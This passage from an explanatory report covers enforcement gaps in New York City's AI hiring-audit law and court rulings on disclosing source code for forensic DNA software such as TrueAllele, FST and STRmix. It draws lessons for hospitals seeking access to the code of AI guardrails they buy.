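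According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit. Job applicants were often unaware of the tools, so they had no reason to complain. A regulator that relies on complaints and published audits will therefore miss the employers that disclose the least.

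Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. They advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits.

### Court orders to show source code

Courts have also made companies reveal the secrets of software that produces evidence for criminal trials. TrueAllele, made by the American company Cybergenetics, analyses DNA samples too small or too mixed for ordinary methods. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit two explanations: that the suspect's DNA is in the sample, or that an unrelated person's is there instead.

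After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code so their expert could check it, and the trial judge refused. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), an appeals court reversed that decision.

The prosecution argued that 36 validation studies had shown TrueAllele worked, and that courts in other states had accepted it without seeing the code. Cybergenetics said that its code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten similar programs, and that the defence could test TrueAllele on data instead.

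The defence replied that none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the other. Upturn, a nonprofit that supported the defence, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies.

The defence also cited FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. FST, too, had passed validation studies, but after a federal judge made the code available, a reviewer found that it dropped some data from the calculation without telling the user. Computer scientists who supported Pickett said this tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

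Cybergenetics would let an expert look at the code only on strict terms. The expert could take notes only by hand, under supervision, and would automatically owe $1 million for a breach. Perlin himself estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The defence wanted its expert to be allowed to examine the code with software and copy extracts for a report. It accepted a ban on experts with an interest in competing products, and court penalties for anyone who wilfully broke the rules.

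The appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. It left the details to the trial judge but considered the defence's terms reasonable. It pointed to a model order from a federal court in California that handles some of the world's most valuable patent cases. That order lets experts print extracts of code and sets no automatic fine. A hospital negotiating access to a guardrail's code could start from the same terms.

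Reading code may not be the best way to find errors. In reply to the ruling, the makers of STRmix, a rival program, said that outsiders had inspected its code three times without finding an error that affected its performance, although some were present (STRmix, 2021). Users and developers had found all 14 known errors by noticing odd results or by repeating calculations another way. STRmix's makers have an interest in defending their product, but the court also acknowledged that testing had first revealed STRmix's errors. FST is better evidence that reading code helps to find errors.

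Other courts have found testing sufficient. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that TrueAllele's results were admissible without the source code. TrueAllele had given a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson's DNA on a gun. The defence had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and access to a computer with TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles.

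The court also relied on five other programs, which it said had all given similar ratios. Perlin lists their ratios in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, and they range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five programs linked Anderson to the gun, and the two that Perlin calls the most powerful gave ratios in the trillions. But the highest ratio was about ten billion times the lowest, so the comparison supports TrueAllele's link between Anderson and the gun much better than it supports the size of TrueAllele's ratio.

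The two courts also applied different legal tests. The New Jersey court asked whether the relevant scientific communities, including computer scientists, generally accepted the software. The court in Anderson's case asked whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, and declined to require that computer scientists accept it.

One of the New Jersey court's arguments was that a likelihood ratio has no known true value, so nobody can check directly whether 11.5 trillion is right. That argument applies less well to guardrails because a pharmacist can check a guardrail's verdicts. A hospital would need the code mainly to look for hidden exceptions. If it sued its vendor, it could ask for a similar order, since American courts often allow access to source code in commercial cases.

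### Staff and findings that compulsion can't supply

A regulator that can obtain every document still needs people who can evaluate what the documents show. New York City's department had legal power to act on all 17 potential violations the comptroller found, but it had recognised only one. The EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts, but many of the people who understand these systems work for the companies it supervises or sell services to them.

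Even experts who can see a product's code may not review it fully. STRmix's makers have a policy of showing defence experts the code under a confidentiality agreement. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), computer scientists for the defence said that a comprehensive review of the program was essential, but none had completed one for the hearing. The judge admitted the STRmix evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument.

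Confidentiality also limits who can learn from a review. In an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, a judge let defence experts read TrueAllele's code under a protective order. Ellis pleaded guilty, so no trial tested what they had found. One of the experts later testified for Anderson, but didn't link the defence's argument about typical software error rates to any fault in TrueAllele. Anderson's lawyers hadn't asked for permission to use material from the earlier review, and the appeals court counted this against them. Readers of the ruling can't tell whether the expert had found no faults in the code or wasn't free to disclose them.

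Private buyers may not learn what a regulator finds. A regulator that examines a guardrail may find a high miss rate and still be unable to publish the evidence. If it publishes nothing, a hospital considering the guardrail can't tell whether the product passed, is still under investigation, or was never examined. Even a public finding of compliance shows only that the company met its legal obligations, which may not include a maximum miss rate.

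The duty of confidentiality generally binds the regulator, not the vendor, so the vendor can still share its own documents. The hospital can ask the vendor which authorities have requested information about the product in the past two years, and request the same documents under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor has already prepared them, so it can't plausibly claim they don't exist or would take too long to produce.
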